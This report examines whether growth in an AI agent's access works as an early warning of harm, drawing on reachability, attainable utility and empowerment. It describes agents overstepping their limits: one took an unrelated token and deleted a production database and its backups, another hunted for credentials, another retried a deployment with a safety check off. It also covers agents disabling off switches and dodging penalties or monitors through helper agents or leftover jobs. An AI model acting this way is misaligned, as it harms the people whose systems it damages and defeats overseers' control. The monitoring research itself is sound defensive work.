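# Option-set expansion as an early-warning signal in AI agent trajectories

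## What an agent's option set is, and why its growth might be a warning

An AI agent's option set is everything the agent could do or bring about from its current position. The set grows when the agent gains something that lets it do more, such as a password, a route into another network or a new tool. Option-set expansion is this growth during a single task. It might warn people who supervise agents before harm occurs. For example, an agent must be able to open a company's database before it can delete it, so someone monitoring the agent's access might notice the change before the deletion.

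The proposal to treat this growth as an early warning draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards), computer security and the study of industrial accidents. It is not an established metric, and there is no agreement on what unit to use or how large a jump should cause concern.

### Agents, tools and trajectories

An agent here is a large language model with some memory and a set of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes tools as functions that the agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. An email tool, for example, lets an agent send an email, whereas a chatbot can only draft one. Stein estimates from download counts for published tools that the share of use going to tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

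A program called the harness passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trajectory as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls and intermediate results. It distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database has no reservation. A warning about a harmful outcome has to come from the trajectory.

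*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A trajectory is the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. The process is a Markov decision process if those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that this is best read as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a coding agent, the state must include which passwords the agent has read. Two moments with identical files on disk are different states if the agent has seen a password in only one of them.

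The standard formalism already allows an agent's available actions to depend on its state. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot that collects empty drink cans can search or wait when its battery is high, and can also recharge when its battery is low.

The definition of an option set needs amending for language-model agents. *ProgAgent* (2026) models these agents as partially observable processes, in which the environment's state includes databases, files and executable tools, but the agent receives only observations of that state. For example, a password in an unopened file is part of the state, even though the agent may not know it is there.

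An agent's option set has to cover the outcomes it can reach as well as the actions it can take. The list of actions the harness will accept at a given step, which *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) writes as 𝒜ₜ, can be too coarse on its own. A coding agent may have a single tool, "run this command", so the list never changes, but each new password greatly changes what a command can accomplish. In Stein's everyday example, ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser plus login details, or through code execution plus an access token. Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system that their holder may use it) therefore matter as much as tools do.

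### Access in hand and potential reach

Suppose a software team asks a coding agent to repair a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The team's token gives the agent access to three resources: the code repository, the build logs and the test runner. A key that someone left in a configuration file gives access to two more, a storage bucket and a secrets store for the company's passwords. The secrets store contains a second key, which gives access to the payment service and the production database, which customers depend on.

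Access in hand is what the agent can use immediately with the credentials and tools it holds. It goes from 3 to 5 when the agent reads the key in the configuration file, and from 5 to 7 when it reads the key in the secrets store. Potential reach is everything the agent could eventually use through any sequence of steps, including taking further credentials. It is 7 from the start because the chain of keys was already in place. The team could cut it to 3 by deleting the key from the configuration file. The agent's actions in this example never change potential reach, so a signal meant to change during the work has to track either access in hand or how close the agent is to resources it can't yet use.

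Discounting is the usual way to express nearness. In the textbook formalism, a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^(k−1) of its value, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose opening the production database is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. At the start the agent needs four actions: read the first key, open the secrets store, read the second key, and open the database. The reward comes with the fourth action, so it counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. Each key the agent reads brings the reward closer, so it is discounted less.

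| Moment | Access in hand | Potential reach | Discounted worth of opening the production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 3 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Agent has read the first key | 5 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Agent has read the second key | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |

Computer security has long made a similar distinction. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* separates whether a program currently has permission to use something from whether it will eventually gain permission. Current permission depends only on the present arrangement of access rights, but eventual permission also depends on how everything that could grant access behaves, which nobody can predict in general. An analyst can instead compute a cautious bound, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The potential reach of 7 is such a bound. It gives a "maybe" for the four resources the agent cannot yet open and a "no" for everything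 the company owns outside those seven. *Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), later proposed formal definitions of the current and eventual bounds.

Miller and Shapiro also separate permission from authority, which further complicates counting. Permission covers what a program may do directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Karp (2026), writing on a security mailing list, gives the example of a service that updates a database on request. Someone with permission to call the service has authority to make the update without holding a key to the database. The counts 3, 5 and 7 omit such indirect effects, so they are too low wherever one resource acts on another.

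### Precursors and lead time

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines accident precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Another chapter in the same volume, *Understanding Accident Precursors*, defines a precursor as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable one. This definition fits the coding agent better. An agent holding the production key has one ingredient of a deleted database, but it has not run the destructive command.

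Precursors are attractive because they are much more common than accidents, so they can show a trend even when almost no accidents are on record. For agents, the term "precursor signal" covers only precursors that an observer can measure and see in time to act. The interval between signal and harm is the lead time, which can be counted in seconds or steps. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), a study of agents that manage computer networks, uses steps. Its verifiers try to predict whether harm will occur within k actions, starting with the one being examined.

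The same event can look very different when measured in steps rather than seconds. In April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses run on. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch in the company's test environment and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it in a single call that deleted the production database and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

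Whether the lead time was useful depends on who or what was supposed to respond. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and stop the agent. But the agent found the token before using it, and a program that holds each command for a check could have acted in between.

### Four premises

The case for option-set expansion as a warning rests on four claims:

1. An observer can measure the growth while the agent works.
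2. Agents tend to expand their options, and the agents that go on to do harm are among those that do.
3. Expansion comes before the harm, with a useful lead time.
4. Honest work does not produce the same growth so often that it buries the signal.

Evidence could sink any of these without touching the others.

Measuring an agent's option set requires knowing what each credential opens. PocketOS staff had created a token to add and remove web domains, and in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* the company says it did not know that the token also gave full authority over its hosting provider's interface, including the power to delete production volumes. A monitor that relied on the company's understanding would have recorded only a small gain, access to some domain settings, when the agent obtained the token. If most credentials in real systems are like this one, the measure would track what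 credentials are believed to allow rather than what they actually allow, and the first premise would be false in practice even though the arithmetic is easy.

There is a theoretical argument that many different goals give an agent reason to gain options, and there are recorded cases of agents trying to do so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. How often such things happen depends heavily on the setting. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Not all of those actions expand the option set. With Claude Code, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out what the agent was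 allowed to do and 17.1% on the same scenarios without that text.

Many harmful trajectories in which access stayed flat would count against the second premise. Anthropic lists five examples from its incident log, and the search for tokens is the only one in which the agent tries to gain access. In the others, the agent deletes remote branches, tries to cancel a job that may belong to someone else, moves to post a private script on an outside service, and retries a deployment with a safety check switched off, all with access it seems to have had already. Five chosen examples do not give a rate, but they do show that harm without expansion is ordinary.

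An agent may also start with far more access than it needs. Miller and Shapiro complain that a game of Solitaire, which needs little more than its own window, runs with all of its user's authority and could read the user's email. Similarly, a coding agent launched from a senior engineer's account might start with access to all 7 resources, and its count would then stay at 7 whatever it did.

The premise about lead time fails if agents usually gain access and do damage in one step. For example, an agent could write a short script that reads a key, opens the database and deletes a table, leaving a lead time of zero actions. The premise would also fail if expansion came very early in nearly every long task, hours before anything went wrong, because it would then carry almost no information about the harm.

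An agent's option set can also grow during honest work. The build in the running example may be failing because it cannot fetch a file from the storage bucket, and the team might be glad to have the agent open the bucket. Growth that the person in charge asked for, or would approve, is authorised expansion, and an alarm on it is a false alarm. The fourth premise is wrong if jumps in honest trajectories are as large and about as frequent as jumps in trajectories that end badly. Adjusting the threshold would only partly help, since the National Academy of Engineering warns that a low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system with false alarms and a high one can miss events that matter.

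### Capability tests, rules and intentions

A capability test measures how well an agent performs, typically as a pass rate over a set of tasks. The option set depends on the agent's position as well as its skill. Skill matters because a model too weak to recognise a key in a configuration file would stay at 3 resources, and a strong model can do more with the same 7 resources than a weak one. But the model's underlying skill normally stays the same throughout a trajectory, so when access in hand goes from 3 to 7 in an afternoon, the change has come from what the agent picked up.

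The signal also differs from a rule that forbids an action. Rules usually apply to one action at a time, and every action in a chain may be allowed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. The coding agent has permission to read configuration files, and the secrets store accepts a valid key from anyone. A checker that looks at single calls may find nothing wrong while the number of options available to the agent grows.

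An agent's option set can expand without the agent breaking any rule or exceeding anyone's wishes. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines the unsafe actions in a state as those the agent can execute minus those it is authorised to take. If we apply this definition to resources and only the original three are authorised, the number of unauthorised resources the agent can use goes from 0 to 2 to 4 as it reads the two keys. If the team also approves the storage bucket and the secrets store, the option set still grows to 5 resources, but the number of unauthorised ones stays at 0 until the agent reads the second key. Option-set expansion is growth in what the agent can use, so an observer has to find out separately what it is authorised to use.

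You also can't tell from the count what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and goes past what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what a resource is, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Any of these could lead the coding agent to the second key, and the counts would be 3, 5 and 7 in every case, so whoever responded to the alarm would still have to find out which reason applied.

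## Reachability and attainable utility

Two well-developed measures of an agent's options come from research on side effects. A side effect is damage that an agent does on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path across a room. Designers can't list every possible side effect in advance, so in 2018 and 2019 researchers proposed general penalties that reduce an agent's reward during training whenever it changes what it could reach or achieve afterwards.

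A monitor could calculate the same quantities while an agent works and raise an alarm where the training method would have subtracted reward. This has two problems. The standard version of the reachability penalty ignores gains, so it stays at zero when an agent picks up a key. More fundamentally, if the world model is complete and the number of steps is unlimited, an agent's own actions can never give it options it didn't already have.

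### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent can reach with certainty in one step scores 0.9, one it can reach with certainty in two steps scores 0.81, and one it can never reach scores 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

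The simplest penalty along these lines is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is a baseline, the state that serves as the comparison. It rises as the baseline gets harder to return to. The trouble is that any irreversible act pushes it straight to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore averaged over all states:

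d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

|S| is the number of states. They call this relative reachability. During training the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In one of their tests, an agent had to move a box out of its way. Under the simple penalty it pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. Under relative reachability it took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside.

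Their worked example has two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes two of these states permanently unreachable, "both whole" and "only the second broken". With γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With γ = 0.9 it is (1 + 0.9)/4, or 0.475, because "only the second broken" was already one step away before the first vase broke. The other two states become easier to reach. The reachability of "only the first broken" rises from 0.9 to 1, and that of "both broken" from 0.81 to 0.9, but the max(…, 0) in the formula discards both gains.

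This truncation makes relative reachability useless for detecting new access. When the coding agent in the running example reads the key in the configuration file, four resources become easier to reach and none becomes harder to reach, so relative reachability is 0. It is 0 again when the agent reads the second key. It would first rise if the agent deleted the production database and no backup existed, because every state containing the customers' data would then be unreachable, but by then the harm would already have happened.

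Krakovna and colleagues point out, though, that one could use the absolute difference instead of truncating, and a monitor could reverse the subtraction and keep only the gains.

### Choosing a baseline

Growth in an agent's option set has to be measured against a baseline. The obvious choice, the state in which the task began, works badly when other things are changing too. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at the end of it. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again. With this baseline, an agent under the relative reachability penalty therefore took the dish off the belt, although the sushi had nothing to do with its task. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, it scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

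The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world as well, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to rescue it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for every step that the rescued vase stays whole. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

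The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. However, the baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating many steps of doing nothing from both states and comparing the two futures.

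The choice of baseline determines whether a monitor attributes growth to the agent when someone else caused it. If an administrator gives the coding agent a new role at noon, comparison with the starting state shows the same jump as if the agent had taken a key. The inaction baseline removes the jump if the administrator would have made the grant anyway, but it requires simulating the whole day without the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline requires simulating only the omission of the last action. It also identifies the step that caused each jump, which is what someone deciding whether to stop an agent wants to know. A monitor using this baseline would have to add up the jumps to detect a large gain made in many small steps.

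"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If that crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, a coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave things worse than if it had carried on.

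### Why potential reach cannot grow

If an agent can get from state x to state x′ with one action, then it can reach from x every state it can reach from x′, by taking that action first. This holds at every step of a trajectory, so the set of states the agent could eventually reach may shrink but never grows.

The same result follows from the way Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability. With γ = 1, for any y other than x,

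R(x; y) = max_a Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y)

where p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. The left side takes the best action available. Whatever action the agent actually chooses, its average reachability afterwards can't exceed that maximum. The word "average" matters when chance is involved. If a key works half the time and the agent gets one try, the probability of opening the lock is 0.5 beforehand and either 0 or 1 afterwards. A lucky outcome can raise it, but no choice of action raises it on average.

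A complete model also has to include people. If the model includes an administrator who might give the agent a new role, that role is within the agent's potential reach from the start. If the model leaves the administrator out, the agent's potential reach can grow, but only through the administrator's actions.

This is why the potential reach in the running example stayed at 7. It also constrains the whole proposal. A measure of what an agent can do will rise as the agent takes keys only if the measure discounts distant outcomes, stops counting after some number of steps, or depends on what the agent or the observer knows.

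To show how discounting and step limits behave, we treat each of the seven resources as a target and count opening the secrets store and taking its key as one step. At the start, three resources are one step away, two are two steps away (the agent must read the first key, then open the resource), and the payment service and production database are three steps away. With γ = 0.9, the average reachability is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.729)/7, or 0.825. Once the agent has the first key, the average is (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81)/7, or 0.874. With both keys, all seven resources are one step away and the average is 0.900.

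| Moment | Resources within 1 step | Within 2 steps | With no limit | Average reachability, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.825 |
| Agent has the first key | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.874 |
| Agent has both keys | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.900 |

Access in hand is reachability with a limit of one step. A limit of two steps gives an earlier warning, because the count reaches 7 as soon as the agent has the first key. With a limit of three, the count is 7 from the beginning and provides no information. The limit controls the lead time, and the right setting depends on how many steps the dangerous resources are from the agent's starting point. That distance varies between companies.

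The discounted average rises only slightly, and not in proportion to the danger. The first key adds 0.049 and the second only 0.026, even though the second opens the production database, because the first key brings four resources a step closer and the second brings two. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. If the payment service and the production database counted ten times as much as the rest, each key would add 0.072. Somebody would have to know which resources should count more and choose their weights.

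Discounting also limits how fast a reachability measure can rise. If the model is complete and deterministic, one action can bring a target at most one step closer, so it can multiply the target's reachability by at most 1/γ, about 1.11 here. Under these conditions, a monitor that alerts only on larger single-step increases would never trigger.

Measures that depend on an observer's knowledge can jump much further. An observer who hasn't looked inside the configuration file might put the chance of a usable key there at 5%, so the measure would jump when the agent reads one. But these measures can also change when nothing about the agent has changed. If PocketOS had discovered halfway through the task that its domain token could delete production volumes, a reading based on the company's knowledge would have jumped then, regardless of how long the agent had held the token.

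### Attainable utility preservation

Getting to a state is a narrow idea of what an agent can do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ask instead how well the agent could do at various goals if it switched to them. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never receives as tasks and which serve only for measurement. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility: the discounted reward the agent would collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

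PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The method, attainable utility preservation, trains the agent on R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s). R is the ordinary task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and SCALE is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability if it does nothing. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only for losses. An average of attainable utility over a whole distribution of goals leads to POWER, the quantity in several theorems about power-seeking.

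Suppose a security team watches the coding agent with three auxiliary goals, each with a value from 0 to 1: running the test suite, altering a record in the production database, and copying customer data to an outside server. The team computes the values from the credentials the agent holds. If the agent does nothing, the values are 0.8, 0 and 0.1. If it reads the second key, they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The changes are 0, 0.7 and 0.4, which total 1.1. Dividing by SCALE (0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9) gives 1.22. An agent that started with broad access and a SCALE of 9 would score only 0.12 for the same gain, so a monitor that divides by SCALE will understate gains by agents that are already powerful.

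The penalty covers gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues defend this choice with a shutdown example. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once switched off, it can't achieve anything, so hiding or disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, compared with doing nothing. The agent receives a large penalty for this if changes in either direction count, but none if only losses do.

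Comparing an action with a single step of inaction can make a large gain in options look small, which is a serious problem for a monitor. In the example above, the team used a value of 0 because it assumed the agent could do nothing to the production database without already holding the second key. A complete model would give a higher value, because an agent that waits a step can still read the key on the next step if the key stays where it is. With γ = 0.9, its attainable values after waiting are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the total change drops from 1.1 to 0.12.

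Turner and colleagues found the same effect in the shutdown case. With the discount of 0.996 from their experiments, staying switched on forever is worth 250. An agent that disables its switch now can expect 250, and one that waits a step before disabling it can expect 249, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. They fixed this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice. By the end of those steps, the chance to disable the switch has passed, so the two futures differ sharply. This works because shutdown has a deadline. A key in a configuration file usually has none and can still be read after nine steps of waiting, so a longer rollout doesn't help with ordinary credentials. Only a monitor that measures the access the agent already has, or what it knows, can get the large reading of 1.1.

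### The experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one mistake for the agent to avoid. The agent can push a crate into a corner in Options, bump into a person in Damage, and disable its off switch in Correction. Offset is a version of the vase on the belt, and Interference tests whether the agent blocks a moving pallet unrelated to its task. The agents had 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. The table shows which methods achieved the best outcome.

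| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, penalising losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, no world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
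| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The relative reachability agent here counted only losses and used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their baseline and their choice of which changes to count, so the result reflects those choices more than reachability itself.

More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in Options, even though none of them was about crates or people. The researchers' explanation is that attainable utilities tend to change together. Wedging a crate in a corner makes an agent worse at many goals, so a few arbitrary ones are enough to detect the effect.

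*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a set of tasks modelled on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. These worlds have billions of states. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the side effect is damage to green patterns, which doesn't affect its reward. The researchers used one auxiliary goal, produced by training a small network to compress the agent's observations into a single number.

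The researchers compared the penalized agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On the easiest building task, the penalized agent caused 27.8% as much damage. On a harder building task with more green cells, it caused 63% as much damage and earned less reward. On the task where cells appear at random, it caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. On the removal task, it caused about three quarters as much damage. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain.

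These experiments are good evidence that attainable utility responds to damage, at least in simple worlds, but they provide much less evidence about early warning. The side effects in SafeLife, Options and Damage are all losses. Only Correction tests whether counting gains matters, using an off switch in a small grid. The researchers measured how agents behaved after training against the penalty. They didn't test whether a high penalty tends to come before harm in agents that never trained against it.

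The paper on SafeLife also gives an upper bound on how much one step can raise an agent's attainable utility. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the step is certain to succeed, it can raise attainable utility for any goal by at most 1. The maximum attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Like the corresponding limit on reachability, this bound assumes a complete model.

### From a training penalty to a monitor's reading

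Later work on language-model agents has mostly used the part of these ideas that deals with losses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tool calls by whether anyone can reverse them, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. Before a call goes through, *POLAR* (2026) searches for tools that would reverse or compensate for the action. It gives a lower score if the compensation is only partial and a score of 0 if the action permanently uses something up. A check of this kind should stop an agent from deleting a production database. It is less likely to stop the agent from reading a key, because nothing in the system needs undoing, although *Can You Undo It?* does explicitly address the disclosure of information.

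Other researchers measure side effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This method requires a record of what changed and a statement of what the user allowed, but not an estimate of what the agent could have done.

The closest descendant of attainable utility preservation is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). It keeps the form of the formula but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. This makes the penalty practical for language-model agents, but the sum now reflects how concerning the overseers rate an action, which may or may not be related to the agent's options.

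Designers of a monitor that tracks options must decide who chooses the auxiliary goals. Random goals worked in grid worlds, where most goals involve the same few objects, but in a company's computer systems a random goal might concern the spacing in a log file. Turner and colleagues speculated that a small set of goals somewhat relevant to the task would be enough when an agent can't see the whole state. A security team could write such a set, including goals like "delete customer data" or "create a new administrator account". The monitor's readings would then be easy to interpret, but it would miss gains that affect only goals the team hadn't thought of. This approach would also lose part of the method's original appeal, which was that designers didn't have to specify what counts as damage.

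The values are harder to obtain. In the grid worlds, each agent spent 4,000 episodes exploring at random before it began to favour its best actions. The SafeLife agents trained for a million steps on the auxiliary goal. Operators won't let an agent explore a live payment service at random, so the values have to come from another source, such as a map of permissions or a model that predicts each action's effects.

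Language models can make such predictions, but they do worst on actions that change something the action doesn't name, where accuracy matters most. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models as simulators of text-based environments. Average success was 16.37 points lower for actions that change one named thing than for actions that change nothing. It was 22.44 points lower for actions that also change something unnamed than for actions that change only several named things. The call that destroyed PocketOS's data also had an unnamed effect, because it named a storage volume but deleted the backups too.

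Qᵢ assumes that the agent pursues goal i as well as possible. A real agent may hold a key without realising what it opens, so the value can overstate the danger. For a safety measure, overstating danger is probably better than understating it, but it will produce alarms about agents that would never have found a way to achieve the goal.

A monitor also has good reason to keep gains and losses separate, although adding them up makes sense in training, where the designer wants the agent to avoid both. Suppose the coding agent reads the second key and also breaks the test suite, so that the first of its three values falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The absolute total is 1.6 and the net change is 0.6, but the person on duty can't tell from either figure that the agent has gained 1.1 and lost 0.5. The gain is a possible precursor and a reason to check what the agent may do next, while the loss means that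 something has already broken.

Training that penalises each gain also changes the agent's behaviour, whereas monitoring does not. The agent will look for routes that avoid gains, so those that remain are mostly ones the task requires. An agent without this training will pick up access whenever it is convenient, so its readings will be higher and noisier even during honest work.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see the full state. For each auxiliary goal, the penalty compares the average value under the agent's beliefs after acting with the average under its beliefs after doing nothing. The designer chooses these goals, and Nayebi's examples include whether the off switch still works. Because beliefs can change sharply in one step, such a measure could detect the moment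 an agent learns of a key.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a working monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, rather than whether it could reach one. The monitor reduces each state to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It uses records of past runs to estimate how often one such state follows another, and it raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe drops below a threshold. The estimated risk can rise at any step, because the proof that potential reach can't grow assumes the best possible plan, while the monitor's estimates are based on typical behaviour. In driving simulations, it warned of danger up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds.

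For household agents, prompting the agent again after an alarm cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the usual task completion. These results strongly support the general idea of a precursor signal, but they depend on an expert to define the unsafe states and on a large stock of similar past runs. When a coding agent finds an unexpected key, there may be no similar past runs to draw on.

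### Acting through a second agent

An agent might also gain power without any change in its own measured abilities. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot in a long corridor lined with alcoves. Stepping into an alcove permanently gives a robot the ability to teleport. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. Moving towards an alcove raises the robot's attainable utility for this goal and moving away lowers it, so under a strong penalty on such changes the robot always stays exactly two moves from the nearest alcove.

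It then builds a second robot from nearby parts. The construction never changes how quickly the first robot could get to an alcove, so the penalty stays at zero. When the second robot is ready, the first one stops, and the penalty for doing nothing is zero by definition. The second robot walks into the alcove and teleports wherever the task requires.

The trick works only if the first robot cannot order the second to press the red button. If it could, giving that order would be a quick way to achieve the auxiliary goal, and the first robot's attainable utility would jump. So the first robot has to give up some control over what it has built. More generally, the penalty fails whenever an agent can restrict its own future choices in a way that keeps the measured value down. Armstrong's analysis also suggests that relative reachability resists this trick better than attainable utility does if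 the baseline is complete inaction, because a second agent that destroys things still makes states unreachable, regardless of who assigned it the task.

Turner replied in February 2020 by dropping the separate auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming better at its own task. He argued that an agent builds a powerful helper to get more of its own reward, so that gain should be hard to hide. In the off-switch grid world, the new penalty stopped the agent from disabling its switch at any strength above 0.125, whereas the simple version of the old penalty needed a strength above 1.

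Armstrong answered that an agent could time the construction so that continuing and pausing looked equally good at every step, and that doing nothing would still cancel the penalty afterwards. Turner largely agreed, but thought this was a design problem that further work might solve. Krakovna raised a different objection: if an AI's task is to design new viruses, the revised penalty would apply when it reads biology textbooks, which make it better at the task, but not when it lets a virus escape. Nayebi's later theory covers agents that create other agents, and bounds how often they or their successors will violate its safety conditions, provided the training errors are small.

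The objection applies differently to a monitor, because an agent that was never trained under a penalty has no particular reason to look for this loophole, unless it knows about the monitor and wants to avoid it. But agents often hand work to other programs for ordinary reasons. The coding agent might copy the production key into a nightly job and then finish its session. A monitor that follows only the session would record that the agent no longer has access, even though the job can still open the database.

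An agent's creations are easier to track in a computer system than in a corridor full of robot parts. A new process usually needs an account or a key before it can do anything, so a monitor can add the access held by the processes an agent creates to the agent's own total. This works as long as those processes stay inside the system that the monitor covers.

It is less clear what to do about creations that make no choices. Armstrong imagines a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. Asking how well the boulder could pursue some other goal makes no sense, because it will just keep rolling. A nightly job with one fixed command is similar. Its attainable utility for other goals is close to zero, so the monitor would have to read the command and work out what the job will do.

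## Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) proposed it as a drive that could guide animals and robots when they have no specific task, by making them prefer situations in which they have more influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the field, also titled *Empowerment* (2013), illustrates the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

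Unlike attainable utility, empowerment doesn't require anyone to choose a set of auxiliary goals. It depends only on how many different futures the agent can choose between and how reliably it can choose. Researchers have also estimated it for language-model agents, including when an agent logs in to an administrator's account, which is close to the kind of event a monitor is meant to detect.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

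Mutual information is the amount that one quantity tells you about another. Suppose an observer sees only the result of an agent's action and has to work out which action the agent took. If the agent picks at random among four actions and each leads to a different result, the observer can identify the action with certainty. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two yes-or-no questions, so the result carries 2 bits of information about the action. In general,

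I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

where the sum runs over all actions and results, p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s | a) is the probability that result s follows it, and p(s) is how often s occurs overall. With four distinct results, p(s | a) is 1 for the matching result and p(s) is 1/4, and log₂ 4 is 2.

The answer depends on how often the agent takes each action. If it always does the same thing, the result tells the observer nothing new. Klyubin and colleagues therefore define empowerment as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

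empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

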